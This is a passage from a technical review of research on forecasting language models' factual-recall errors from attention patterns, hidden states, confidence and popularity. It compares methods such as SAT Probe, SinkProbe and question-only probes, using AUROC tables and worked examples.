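In the 21 such comparisons with confidence across the three models, SAT Probe scored lower in 14, tied in one and scored higher in six, to two decimal places. The six were all on citizenship and mother tongue. SAT Probe beat popularity in all 12 comparisons where popularity was available, by 0.01 to 0.18. Combining confidence with the attention features gave a higher AUROC than confidence alone in 13 of the 21 comparisons and a lower AUROC in one. Attention therefore contains some information about errors that confidence doesn't capture. For example, the model gave some wrong answers confidently while paying almost no attention to the subject.

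AUROC does not show a practical difference between confidence and SAT Probe at the extremes of their rankings. When Llama-2 70B's answers about basketball players were ranked by confidence, 88% of the lowest fifth were wrong, compared with 1% of the highest fifth. When SAT Probe ranked the answers, the figures were 73% and 6%.

The mother-tongue result is suspiciously good. The name in a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" hints at the answer. If the model does much better on some languages than others, the probe could score well by using attention patterns that distinguish French names from Russian ones. A baseline given only the name would test this explanation.

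Three datasets had prompts with two constraints, covering books, Nobel Prize winners, and words with given first and last letters. On these, SAT Probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.84, and the probe beat confidence in six of nine comparisons. The researchers kept both orderings of the same pair of constraints on one side of the train-test split. But an author could appear in both training and test data with different dates, which might help the probe.

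### Forecasting an error halfway through

SAT Probe can predict an error before the model has run all its layers, whereas confidence is available only after the last one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained the probe on attention weights from the first layer up to various intermediate layers and averaged the results over three random splits. For Llama-2 7B and 13B, using only the first half of the layers reduced AUROC little or not at all on most datasets. The reduction was slightly larger for Llama-2 70B, because its later layers added useful information.

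A system could use such a forecast to stop when an error is likely or to send the question to a larger model. Stopping halfway saves about half the computation on a prompt, so stopping 20% of prompts saves about 10% overall, minus any computation the larger model uses. The system would also stop some prompts that the model would have answered correctly, so the benefit depends on the threshold as well as the AUROC.

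The early forecast complicates the link to failed extraction. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject in GPT-2 had its largest effect in later layers. If Llama-2 works similarly, attention in the first half of its layers can predict an error before most extraction happens. The forecast might then depend on how poorly the model recognizes the name. But the comparison is loose, because Cheang and colleagues found that much of the subject information in LLaMA-3-8B moves in the middle layers, and some of it may move before the halfway point.

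### One probe for several relations

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a single probe on a mixture of all seven single-constraint datasets, using half of each for training and half for testing. This requires one set of weights to work for birth years, film directors and headquarters alike. The average AUROC across the seven datasets changed as follows:

| Model | Separate probe for each dataset | One shared probe |
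|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The researchers describe the shared probe as competitive with the separate ones and better than popularity. That is accurate for the smallest model, but the shared probe falls further behind the separate ones as model size grows. For football teams in Llama-2 70B, the shared probe scored 0.71, below popularity at 0.76. The test also doesn't show whether the probe works on a new relation, because every relation in the test data was also in the training data.

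### Is the forecast a test of extraction?

SAT Probe forecasts errors on held-out prompts, but this tests the extraction account only weakly, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not fix in advance whether errors should follow more or less attention to the subject. They first compared total attention to the subject with accuracy on birth-year questions and found that accuracy rose with attention. They acknowledge that "aforethought could have suggested either outcome".

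The probe also isn't restricted to treating weaker attention as a sign of error, because training can give any head a positive or negative weight. A better test of the account would use one fixed measure, such as total attention to the subject in a chosen range of layers, and predict more errors when it is lower. The birth-year comparison comes close, since it adds up the attention contributions without fitted weights, but it was exploratory.

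In another task, by contrast, errors came with stronger attention. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, told ten models "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?". The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false. When X was false, all ten models attended more to X before wrong answers than before right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The models appeared to be checking whether X was true instead of answering the question. This task doesn't test factual recall, but it shows that strong attention to the words a question is about doesn't always indicate a correct answer.

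Nguyen and Salim also intervened on attention, which tests more directly whether it causes errors. Reducing attention to false claims raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on them from 59% to 71%. Other models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left manipulating attention to future work, but a similar experiment on factual recall could increase attention to the subject on prompts where SAT Probe predicts an error. This should repair some of the answers if extraction is the problem, but not if enrichment is, because the vector receiving more attention would still lack the fact.

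The probe may also forecast errors partly by estimating how famous the subject is. The researchers trained a regression to predict basketball players' popularity from the same attention weights. On held-out players, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 for all three models. The probe forecasts errors better than the count of site links does, but that count only roughly tracks how often a name appears in training data, and attention might track it better. Comparing only subjects with equal counts would still leave some differences in fame.

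Weak recognition may also cause weak attention, as the steering experiments of Ferrando and colleagues suggested. They found that, even without steering, extraction heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. If weak recognition is the cause, low attention to the subject at "of" could still be a useful warning, but it wouldn't be evidence of a separate failure in extraction.

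The word puzzles suggest that the signal isn't limited to factual recall. When asked for a word that starts with "u" and ends with "d", a model doesn't need to retrieve an attribute of a person or place. For Llama-2 13B, SAT Probe predicted whether the answer would have the right first letter with an AUROC of 0.93, but for the last letter its AUROC was only 0.61. The probe can evidently detect whether a model is following part of a prompt, even when that part doesn't name an entity with stored attributes.

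If the strength of information flow were what predicted errors, a measure that includes the size of the information moved should predict them better than attention weights alone. The researchers tested this by replacing each weight with the length of the vector that the head moves from the constraint to the last position. On single-constraint prompts, this scored higher in eight comparisons, lower in two and the same in 11, but the largest gain was only 0.05. On prompts with two constraints, it usually did worse. Neither version records which attribute the vector contains. The attention weights may still indicate the attribute indirectly, because some heads specialise in particular attributes, but the probe has to learn this link from answers marked right or wrong.

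Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes attends to the constraint and still fails. Cheang and colleagues later found that models attend to the subject as much when making some errors as when answering correctly. This fits the additive account, in which subject heads can carry the wrong attribute. But SAT Probe's test pools all errors, so it can't show whether the probe flags generic answers such as Portland but misses associated ones such as Chicago.

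### From the subject to the whole attention map

Later researchers have reused SAT Probe's measurements for other purposes. For example, *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) uses the attention-contribution measure to study when models rely on supplied text rather than stored knowledge.

Marking the subject is harder in ordinary prose than in a template. In one example from *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the annotation marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the model attends to "Jörmungandr", another name for the same creature. In another, the annotation marks "Bob Bourne", but the model attends to "Bob Bourne's father". These mismatches probably help explain why features tied to the marked subject did poorly at identifying which relation a text expressed. In an error detector, they could make attention to the subject look weak when the model is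 attending to a different name for it.

Several newer detectors avoid this problem by using the whole attention map. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats attention as a network of links between tokens, summarises its structure with eigenvalues, and trains a logistic regression on the largest ones. It tests five settings for how many eigenvalues to keep and reports the best result. If that choice was based on the test data, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

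Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, combine attention with activations in a graph neural network. They prove that their method, CHARM, can reproduce earlier attention-based heuristics, and report that it consistently outperforms other leading approaches and shows promise on datasets it wasn't trained on. But a more flexible detector can also use more patterns unrelated to recall, so its success is weaker evidence for a particular mechanism.

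Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, base their detector on attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. The token that marks the beginning of the text is a common example. For token i in a text of T tokens, a head's sink score is

s(i) = (sum of attention to token i from itself and all later tokens) / (T − i)

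Their method, SinkProbe, keeps the highest few scores from each head and passes them to a logistic regression. It discards the tokens' identities, so it works without identifying the subject. It also uses the attention paid while the model writes its answer, so it assesses a finished answer, whereas SAT Probe can flag a likely error before the first word. SinkProbe outperformed other attention-based detectors in most tests across seven datasets and four models. Binkowski and colleagues show mathematically that the earlier eigenvalue features are sink scores minus each token's attention to itself. They describe the mechanisms behind attention-based detectors as "poorly understood" and do not claim that sinks cause errors.

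Sinks also allow another interpretation of SAT Probe. A head's attention weights at any position add up to 1, so more attention to a sink leaves less for everything else. If a head's attention to the beginning-of-text token rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the weight left for other tokens halves, and attention to the subject can fall from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the subject still gets half of what remains. Low attention to the subject could then mean that the head is doing little on this prompt, rather than that it is attending less to the subject in particular. Dividing attention to the subject by the total attention to all tokens except the sink would help distinguish these possibilities. If this ratio still predicted errors, that would be better evidence that attention to the subject matters.

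## Which errors look like correct recall from the inside?

A model that gives "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace and "Chicago" as Barack Obama's probably makes the two errors for different reasons. The first is a guess about someone it has learned nothing about. The second comes from a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and the same link would correctly complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of". A signal that only measures whether the model is drawing on what it learned about Obama will therefore look the same for the right answer and the wrong one.

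Cheang and colleagues call errors like "Portland" unassociated hallucinations and errors like "Chicago" associated hallucinations. The important difference is how much the answer depends on the subject.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

The two birthplace prompts only illustrate the idea. For the experiment, Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They left out locations because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country. They also left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from the person's name. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each prompt. Software compared the name or date in each answer with the reference answer, and another language model judged the cases that didn't match.

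For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens. They then compared the model's original output probabilities, P, with those after blocking, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. JS is 0 if blocking changes nothing and reaches its maximum (1, with base-2 logarithms) if the two distributions share no possible tokens.

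The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

The divergence can be computed without the gold answer, so it could itself serve as a warning signal. If half of LLaMA's correct answers exceeded the threshold, 1,753 correct answers and 1,406 errors would lie above it. Then 55% of the answers above the threshold would be right, compared with 19% below it. This difference is useful, but almost half of the answers above the threshold would still be wrong.

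### Five signals, tested on each type of error

Cheang and colleagues then tested five signals on the two types separately. Three were trained probes. One read the subject's vectors, as KEEN does, one read attention from the last position to the subject, as SAT Probe does, and one read the last layer's state at the last token. For each type of error, they trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this for five random splits. The other two signals, the probability of the answer and the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, needed no training. The AUROCs were:

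| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject probe | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention probe | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last-token probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The appendix gives different Mistral figures for the subject probe (0.59 and 0.89) and popularity (0.57 and 0.81), but the pattern is the same. Every signal detects unassociated errors well, but on associated errors, answer probability and popularity are close to chance and the probes do only a little better.

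With a cut-off of 0.5, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Sampling several answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model that links Obama strongly to Chicago will tend to repeat "Chicago". The researchers scored agreement among five sampled responses per prompt, which detected LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84 and its associated errors with an AUROC of 0.62. *The Detectability Gap* reports a similar weakness in four models, some of which generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. Errors that recurred across runs were harder to detect, both from agreement between runs and from a signal recorded within a single run. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) studied how answers vary with the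 prompt and concluded that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness".

The activations suggest why the probes fail. In LLaMA, subject vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. Attention's contribution from the subject to the last position was also about as large for associated errors as for correct answers. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the last-token states of different prompts (1 means the same direction) was about 0.2 among correct answers, 0.2 among associated errors and 0.5 among unassociated errors. When little information about the person reaches the last position, prompts built from the same template have similar states there, and a probe can learn to detect that similarity. Associated errors have no such shared state, because each prompt's last-token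 state contains information about a different person.

Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. The researchers trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it to refuse associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the prompts that had produced them.

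### What a single AUROC hides

Most studies report one AUROC for all errors. For a fixed score such as answer probability, this is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = a × AUROC(associated) + (1 − a) × AUROC(unassociated)

where a is the associated share of errors. With LLaMA's figures, it is 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 ≈ 0.80, which looks respectable. If associated errors made up half of all errors, the pooled score would fall to about 0.68, although neither the model nor the signal had changed.

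The share of errors that are associated depends heavily on the subject's popularity. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, LLaMA answered 5% of prompts correctly, made associated errors on 1% and made unassociated errors on 94%. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. At 29%, the pooled AUROC for answer probability would be about 0.75, assuming that answer probability detects each type of error equally well for popular and obscure people. Testing a detector mostly on obscure people therefore overstates how well it would work for users who mostly ask about famous ones.

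Filtering also changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose a confidence filter removes 75% of LLaMA's unassociated errors, along with 20% of its correct answers and 20% of its associated errors. Accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 29% to 49%, but the associated share of errors rises from 16% to 38%. A second filter of the same kind would then remove a smaller share of the errors.

The formula doesn't apply directly to the trained probes, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each type of error. They report that mixing associated errors into the training data reduced performance on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8. A probe that handles both types may therefore do worse than the average of two specialised ones.

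### How far the sorting determines the result

The study sorts errors by blocking attention to the subject, then finds that attention to the subject differs between the two types. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is expected. They regard their other interventions, which corrupt the subject's vectors and the last token's state, as independent support. Corrupting the subject's vectors is only a partly independent test, because those vectors can influence the last position only through attention. The vector lengths and page views are better evidence because measuring them doesn't involve blocking attention.

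The sorting also makes the probes' modest success on associated errors hard to interpret. By definition, every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below that average and the rest are distributed like the associated errors. Consider a probe that measures only dependence on the name and treats stronger dependence as a sign of error. Among pairs of one associated error and one correct answer, it would correctly rank all those with a correct answer from the lower half, and half of the others. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 without any information about truth. None of the probes scored that high. Comparing associated errors only with correct answers above the same threshold would remove this advantage.

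The 16% share also depends on the threshold. Some errors just below the threshold may rely on the subject as much as many correct answers do, but they still count as unassociated. The evidence covers only two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four facts about people, and unfinished sentences.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without sorting errors by attention. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small GPT-2-style models on profiles of half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people created by changing middle names. Detectors based on perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is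 under the model), entropy, attention scores and linear probes distinguished the two groups well when ρ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ approached 0.9.

A mathematical analysis in the same paper suggests the problem is hard to avoid. It models learning as regression on data that follow a strong pattern in some regions and are random in others. Under certain conditions, a learner that fits all its training data and still generalises well also makes confident predictions for unseen points wherever the pattern is strong. A confidence threshold then can't distinguish those unseen points from points the learner has memorised.

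For real models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association by how often Wikipedia articles mention the entities in the question and in the model's answer together:

overlap = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

Detectors did worse on GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as overlap rose. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. Overlap is only a proxy for what a model has learned, but the result extends the pattern to newer models and ordinary questions.

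One example also shows a gap in the attention-based sorting. Asked which academic society "computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve" was elected to in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one, while the overlaps for Adve's name were both below 0.001. The association therefore seems to come from the profession. If a researcher blocked attention only to the name, the answer might barely change, and the rule would label a confident, association-driven error as unassociated.

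Associated errors can also have different causes. A model may know that Obama was born in Honolulu and still answer "Chicago", or it may have learned the wrong city. *HACK* looks for the first kind of error by finding questions a model consistently answers correctly, then changing the prompt until it makes a mistake. Probes trained to detect the confident errors among these outperformed general-purpose methods by only 1–5%. A model that has learned a wrong fact can state it confidently and consistently, so Tong and colleagues consider comparison with external evidence the most direct way to detect the error.

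Reading activations after the model has answered might reveal more. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on such activations in 12 models, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers, which tended to concern more popular subjects and were more often correct. For other answers, the prediction stayed the same, and it changed little even when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. So on popular subjects, the probe seems to use how the answer relates to the question, which might help it detect that "Chicago" doesn't fit "born in". A standard probe on Llama-3-8B scored between 0.70 and 0.89 on four datasets, but these scores pool all errors, so they don't show whether the probe can detect associated ones.

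### When a model has the fact but doesn't recall it

When a model makes an error about a well-known subject, it may still have stored the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts they tested. Each model saw the original passage, then either continued the text or answered a question about the missing fact. The researchers collected eight responses to each task, without intermediate reasoning, and counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

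A fact counted as known only if it met the same threshold on all four questions, asked without the passage. Two of the questions were reversed. For example, a question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

More than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 failed to supply even with intermediate reasoning were encoded, and the share was higher in stronger models. But passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing all four. A model that independently passed each question 92% of the time would know only 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of facts. The rate of recall failure per fact is therefore higher than the error rate on a single prompt.

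The results limit how well a signal for missing facts could predict errors. If fewer than 30% of a model's errors involve missing facts, a signal that detects only those errors will have an AUROC below 0.65, even if it detects all of them. Such a signal could detect more errors in smaller models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

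However, a model may store a fact in its weights and still enrich the subject's representation only weakly when it sees just the subject's name. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. If the passage helps by strengthening the representation of an obscure subject, weak enrichment could still forecast errors, but it would indicate poor access to the fact rather than its absence.

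Reversed questions raise the same possibility. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. The reverse question about Oasis names only the club, so the model has to find the band from its representation of the club. That representation might not include Oasis, even if the representation of Oasis includes the club. In multiple-choice versions, which name the band, models were no worse at reversed questions. This fits weak enrichment of the entity in the question, but failed extraction could also explain it.

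### Correct answers without recall

A model can also be right without recalling the fact. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it recalls her birthplace or because her name looks Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces the PrISM datasets to separate these cases for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt. To count as recall, a confident prediction also had to be correct, concern a subject with over 1,000 page views, and show no sign of a shortcut. Signs of a shortcut included naming the same country when asked only where the person's name was common, and giving the same answer when "he" or "she" replaced the name. The examples of heuristics were confident predictions about invented subjects,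 which the model couldn't have memorised. Predictions about obscure subjects counted as guesses if they appeared for only one wording.

They then blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL and measured the largest fall in the prediction's probability:

| Type of prediction | Example | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | About 80% |
| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia | About 40% |
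| Heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan | Little or none |

The small effect for heuristics is surprising, because a guess based on a name has to use the name. The group also includes predictions driven by the wording of the prompt, and blocking the subject made those more probable, which partly explains the small effect. But the probability fell only slightly even for name-based predictions, and Saynova and colleagues say that this needs further analysis.

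A small neural network identified which of four types a prediction belonged to with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. One type was ordinary text with no fact to complete. The network's inputs were the effects of restoring individual internal states after the researchers had added noise to the subject. It may partly have learned to recognise popular subjects or confident predictions, because the researchers used popularity and confidence to define the types. The result also doesn't show that the network can forecast errors, because the invented subjects have no correct answers.

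Lucky answers may be common in standard tests. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL predictions from CounterFact, the dataset that Geva and colleagues used to study recall, and found signs of a shortcut in 510. The true number could be lower or higher, because the name check would flag a famous Japanese person's citizenship even if the model had recalled it, and other shortcuts could go unnoticed.

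Lucky answers and associated errors both limit how well even a perfect measure of recall can forecast errors. In this invented example, the measure always identifies whether the model drew on what it had learned about the subject:

| | Drew on the subject | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 40 |
| Errors | 20 | 80 |

The measure ranks a correct answer above an error in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs and ties in another 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. The AUROC would be 0.80 without the 20 associated errors, or 0.90 without the 40 lucky answers.

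A warning about a lucky answer is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know whether "Sweden" is right, but it is a success as a test of the recall account, because the model did not recall where Lindgren was born. In the surname experiment of Wang and colleagues, at ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right for at least nine out of ten new people drawn from the same population. A detector that flagged every such guess would correctly identify how the model reached its answer, even though most of the flagged answers would be correct.

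Researchers testing the account therefore need to sort correct answers as well as errors. They can replace "Astrid Lindgren" with an invented Swedish-sounding name and run the prompt again. If the model still answers "Sweden", its original answer is weak evidence of recall, and a warning on that prompt shouldn't count as a false alarm. People's names often suggest their citizenship or mother tongue but rarely their date of birth, so lucky answers should be more common in tests of the first two relations.

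## Do these signals beat confidence, popularity and ordinary probes?

Measuring enrichment or extraction requires full access to a model, and simpler warnings may work just as well. If page views already suggest that a model will get Brenda Johnston's birthplace wrong, nobody needs to examine the vector at "Johnston". A company that only wants a warning system can use whichever signal catches the most errors for the least money. A researcher testing the recall account can't judge it by error prediction alone, because a measure of recall can predict errors less well than another signal even if the account is right, or better for reasons unrelated to recall.

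### What each method needs

| Method | What it reads | When it is available | Cost | Needs answers marked right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Page views or links for the subject | Before the model runs | One lookup | No |
| Text assessor | The wording of the question | Before the model runs | One run of a smaller model | Yes |
| Question-only probe | Hidden state at the end of the question | Before the first word of the answer | One pass over the question | Yes |
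| Answer probability | The model's probabilities for its answer | As the model answers | Almost none | No |
| Self-rated confidence | The model's reply when asked how sure it is | Before or after the answer | One more short prompt | No |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers to one prompt | After all the answers | Often 5 to 20 more answers, plus comparing them | No |
| Probe on the answer | Hidden states after the answer | After the answer | Little beyond the answer itself | Yes |

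Every method needs some answers marked right or wrong to set a threshold, even if computing the score needs none. Popularity is also harder to measure than it seems, because someone has to work out which Brenda Johnston the prompt refers to, and most people with that name will have no Wikipedia page.

Measures of recall fall between these methods in what they require. A fixed measure of enrichment can be computed without labeled answers as soon as the model has read the name, but trained versions such as KEEN and SAT Probe need labeled answers.

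### Confidence is easy to measure badly

Answer probability takes very little compute to obtain, so an internal signal should predict errors better than it does, or at least improve predictions when combined with it. Confidence can seem like a weaker predictor than it is when a study measures it incorrectly.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, 1,200 logic questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The right answer was "yes" for half of them, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" also reflected validity, even though its answers didn't. It always scored "yes" higher, but generally by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, so the gap between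 the two scores gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over this gap shrank to about 0.01. Logic questions don't test factual recall, but a study of recall could exaggerate a probe's advantage in the same way if it compared the probe only with the model's written answers.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a simpler fault in lm-polygraph, a library for measuring uncertainty. For one of its scores, the library prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true, then uses the probability of the word "True". Qwen3 models responded with an option's label instead, so the score was based on the wrong word. On 500 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the score's prediction rejection ratio averaged −0.013, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. Using the probability of the right label raised it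 to 0.756. Almost any probe would have easily beaten the uncorrected score.

### Comparing equally popular subjects

Popularity is an alternative to measures of recall for predicting errors, and it may also explain why those measures work. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, reported in 2023 that models answer more accurately about popular subjects, and Brzezinka starts from this finding. A signal that only tracks a subject's popularity will therefore forecast errors.

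The figures of Cheang and colleagues show how well it could do. LLaMA-3-8B answered 52% of prompts correctly about their most popular group of people and 5% about their least popular group. Suppose a test takes equally many prompts from each, and a signal only separates the two groups. About 91% of the correct answers and 34% of the errors will concern popular people, so

AUROC = 0.91 × 0.66 + 0.5 × (0.91 × 0.34 + 0.09 × 0.66) ≈ 0.79

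Within either group, the same signal would score 0.5. A pooled score of 0.79 for a measure of enrichment would thus be weak evidence that the measure detects anything beyond fame. A fairer test calculates the AUROC separately for subjects with similar page views, or fits a model such as

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × log(page views) + c × confidence + d × signal

and checks on new prompts whether including the signal improves the forecast.

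Brzezinka ran a version of this test without the confidence term, controlling for page views and the kind of subject. Familiarity still predicted errors in Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). On Bielik-11B, the familiarity probe was also better than page views alone for deciding when the model should decline to answer. Methods that use the finished answer predicted errors even better on average, which is unsurprising because they have more information. Brzezinka describes the value of familiarity beyond page views as an open question, so these results are best treated as provisional.

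Equal page views don't guarantee that a model has seen each fact equally often. Obama's page views are the same whether a prompt asks for his birthplace or for a much less discussed fact about him. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compares the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the gold answer, and how often the two appear together (co-occurrence). Of the three, co-occurrence correlates most strongly with accuracy after controlling for the others. Counting how often "Obama" and "Honolulu" appear together requires the gold answer, so co-occurrence can't forecast an error, but researchers can use it afterwards to check whether a signal still predicts errors among facts that are equally common in text.

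The count can be computed in advance by using the model's own answer instead of the gold answer, but a high count could then come from either a well-known fact or a plausible mistake. Wang and colleagues found that detectors did worst on questions where this kind of overlap was highest.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Some of the strongest recent results come from probes that read only the question. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question and averaged it separately over questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

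w = average state before correct answers − average state before wrong answers

A new question scores higher the further its hidden state lies in the direction of w. The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and others to calculate w. They then applied the result unchanged to simple sums and to four kinds of factual and mathematical question not used in either step.

They compared the probe with two baselines. One was a text assessor, a classifier that predicts each model's success from a numerical summary of the question's wording, which a separate OpenAI model produces. The other was self-rated confidence, a percentage that the model gives when asked how likely it is to answer correctly. Each cell below gives the better baseline's AUROC, followed by the probe's:

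| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities' countries | Olympic medals | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
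| Mistral 7B | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

The text assessor, which had no access to the models, beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. On the three new sets of factual questions, the probe won 17 of 18 comparisons, usually by a clear margin. The probe failed on school maths, with scores between 0.50 and 0.60.

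This pattern makes sense if the assessor learned which topics in TriviaQA were hard. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such shortcuts. A model that is strong in science and weak in history will make more errors on history questions, so a predictor can do well by recognising the topic. Binary-choice questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones. Some datasets list only one of several right answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a predictor can learn which topics have faulty marking. Seo and colleagues propose measuring how well a predictor performs using only the question, subtracting that from its full performance, and attributing only the remainder to the model's internals.

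Topics are little help on a set such as birth years, where every question has the same form and only the person differs. The probe must be picking up something about the person, and fame is the obvious candidate. The correct answers that Mistral 7B's probe scored highest included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring errors was A. A. Milne's birth year, which the model put ten years too late. Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare the probe with popularity or answer probability. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test on basketball players' birth years, Wikidata links alone, as a measure of popularity, reached 0.74, which is within the range of the probe's scores here. The two studies used different models and people, so the comparison is loose, but it makes popularity the most important missing baseline.

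### Can another model's hidden states do the same job?

A probe that detects a model's failure to recall a fact should work better on that model's hidden states than on those of another model reading the same question, because the failure happens in the first model.

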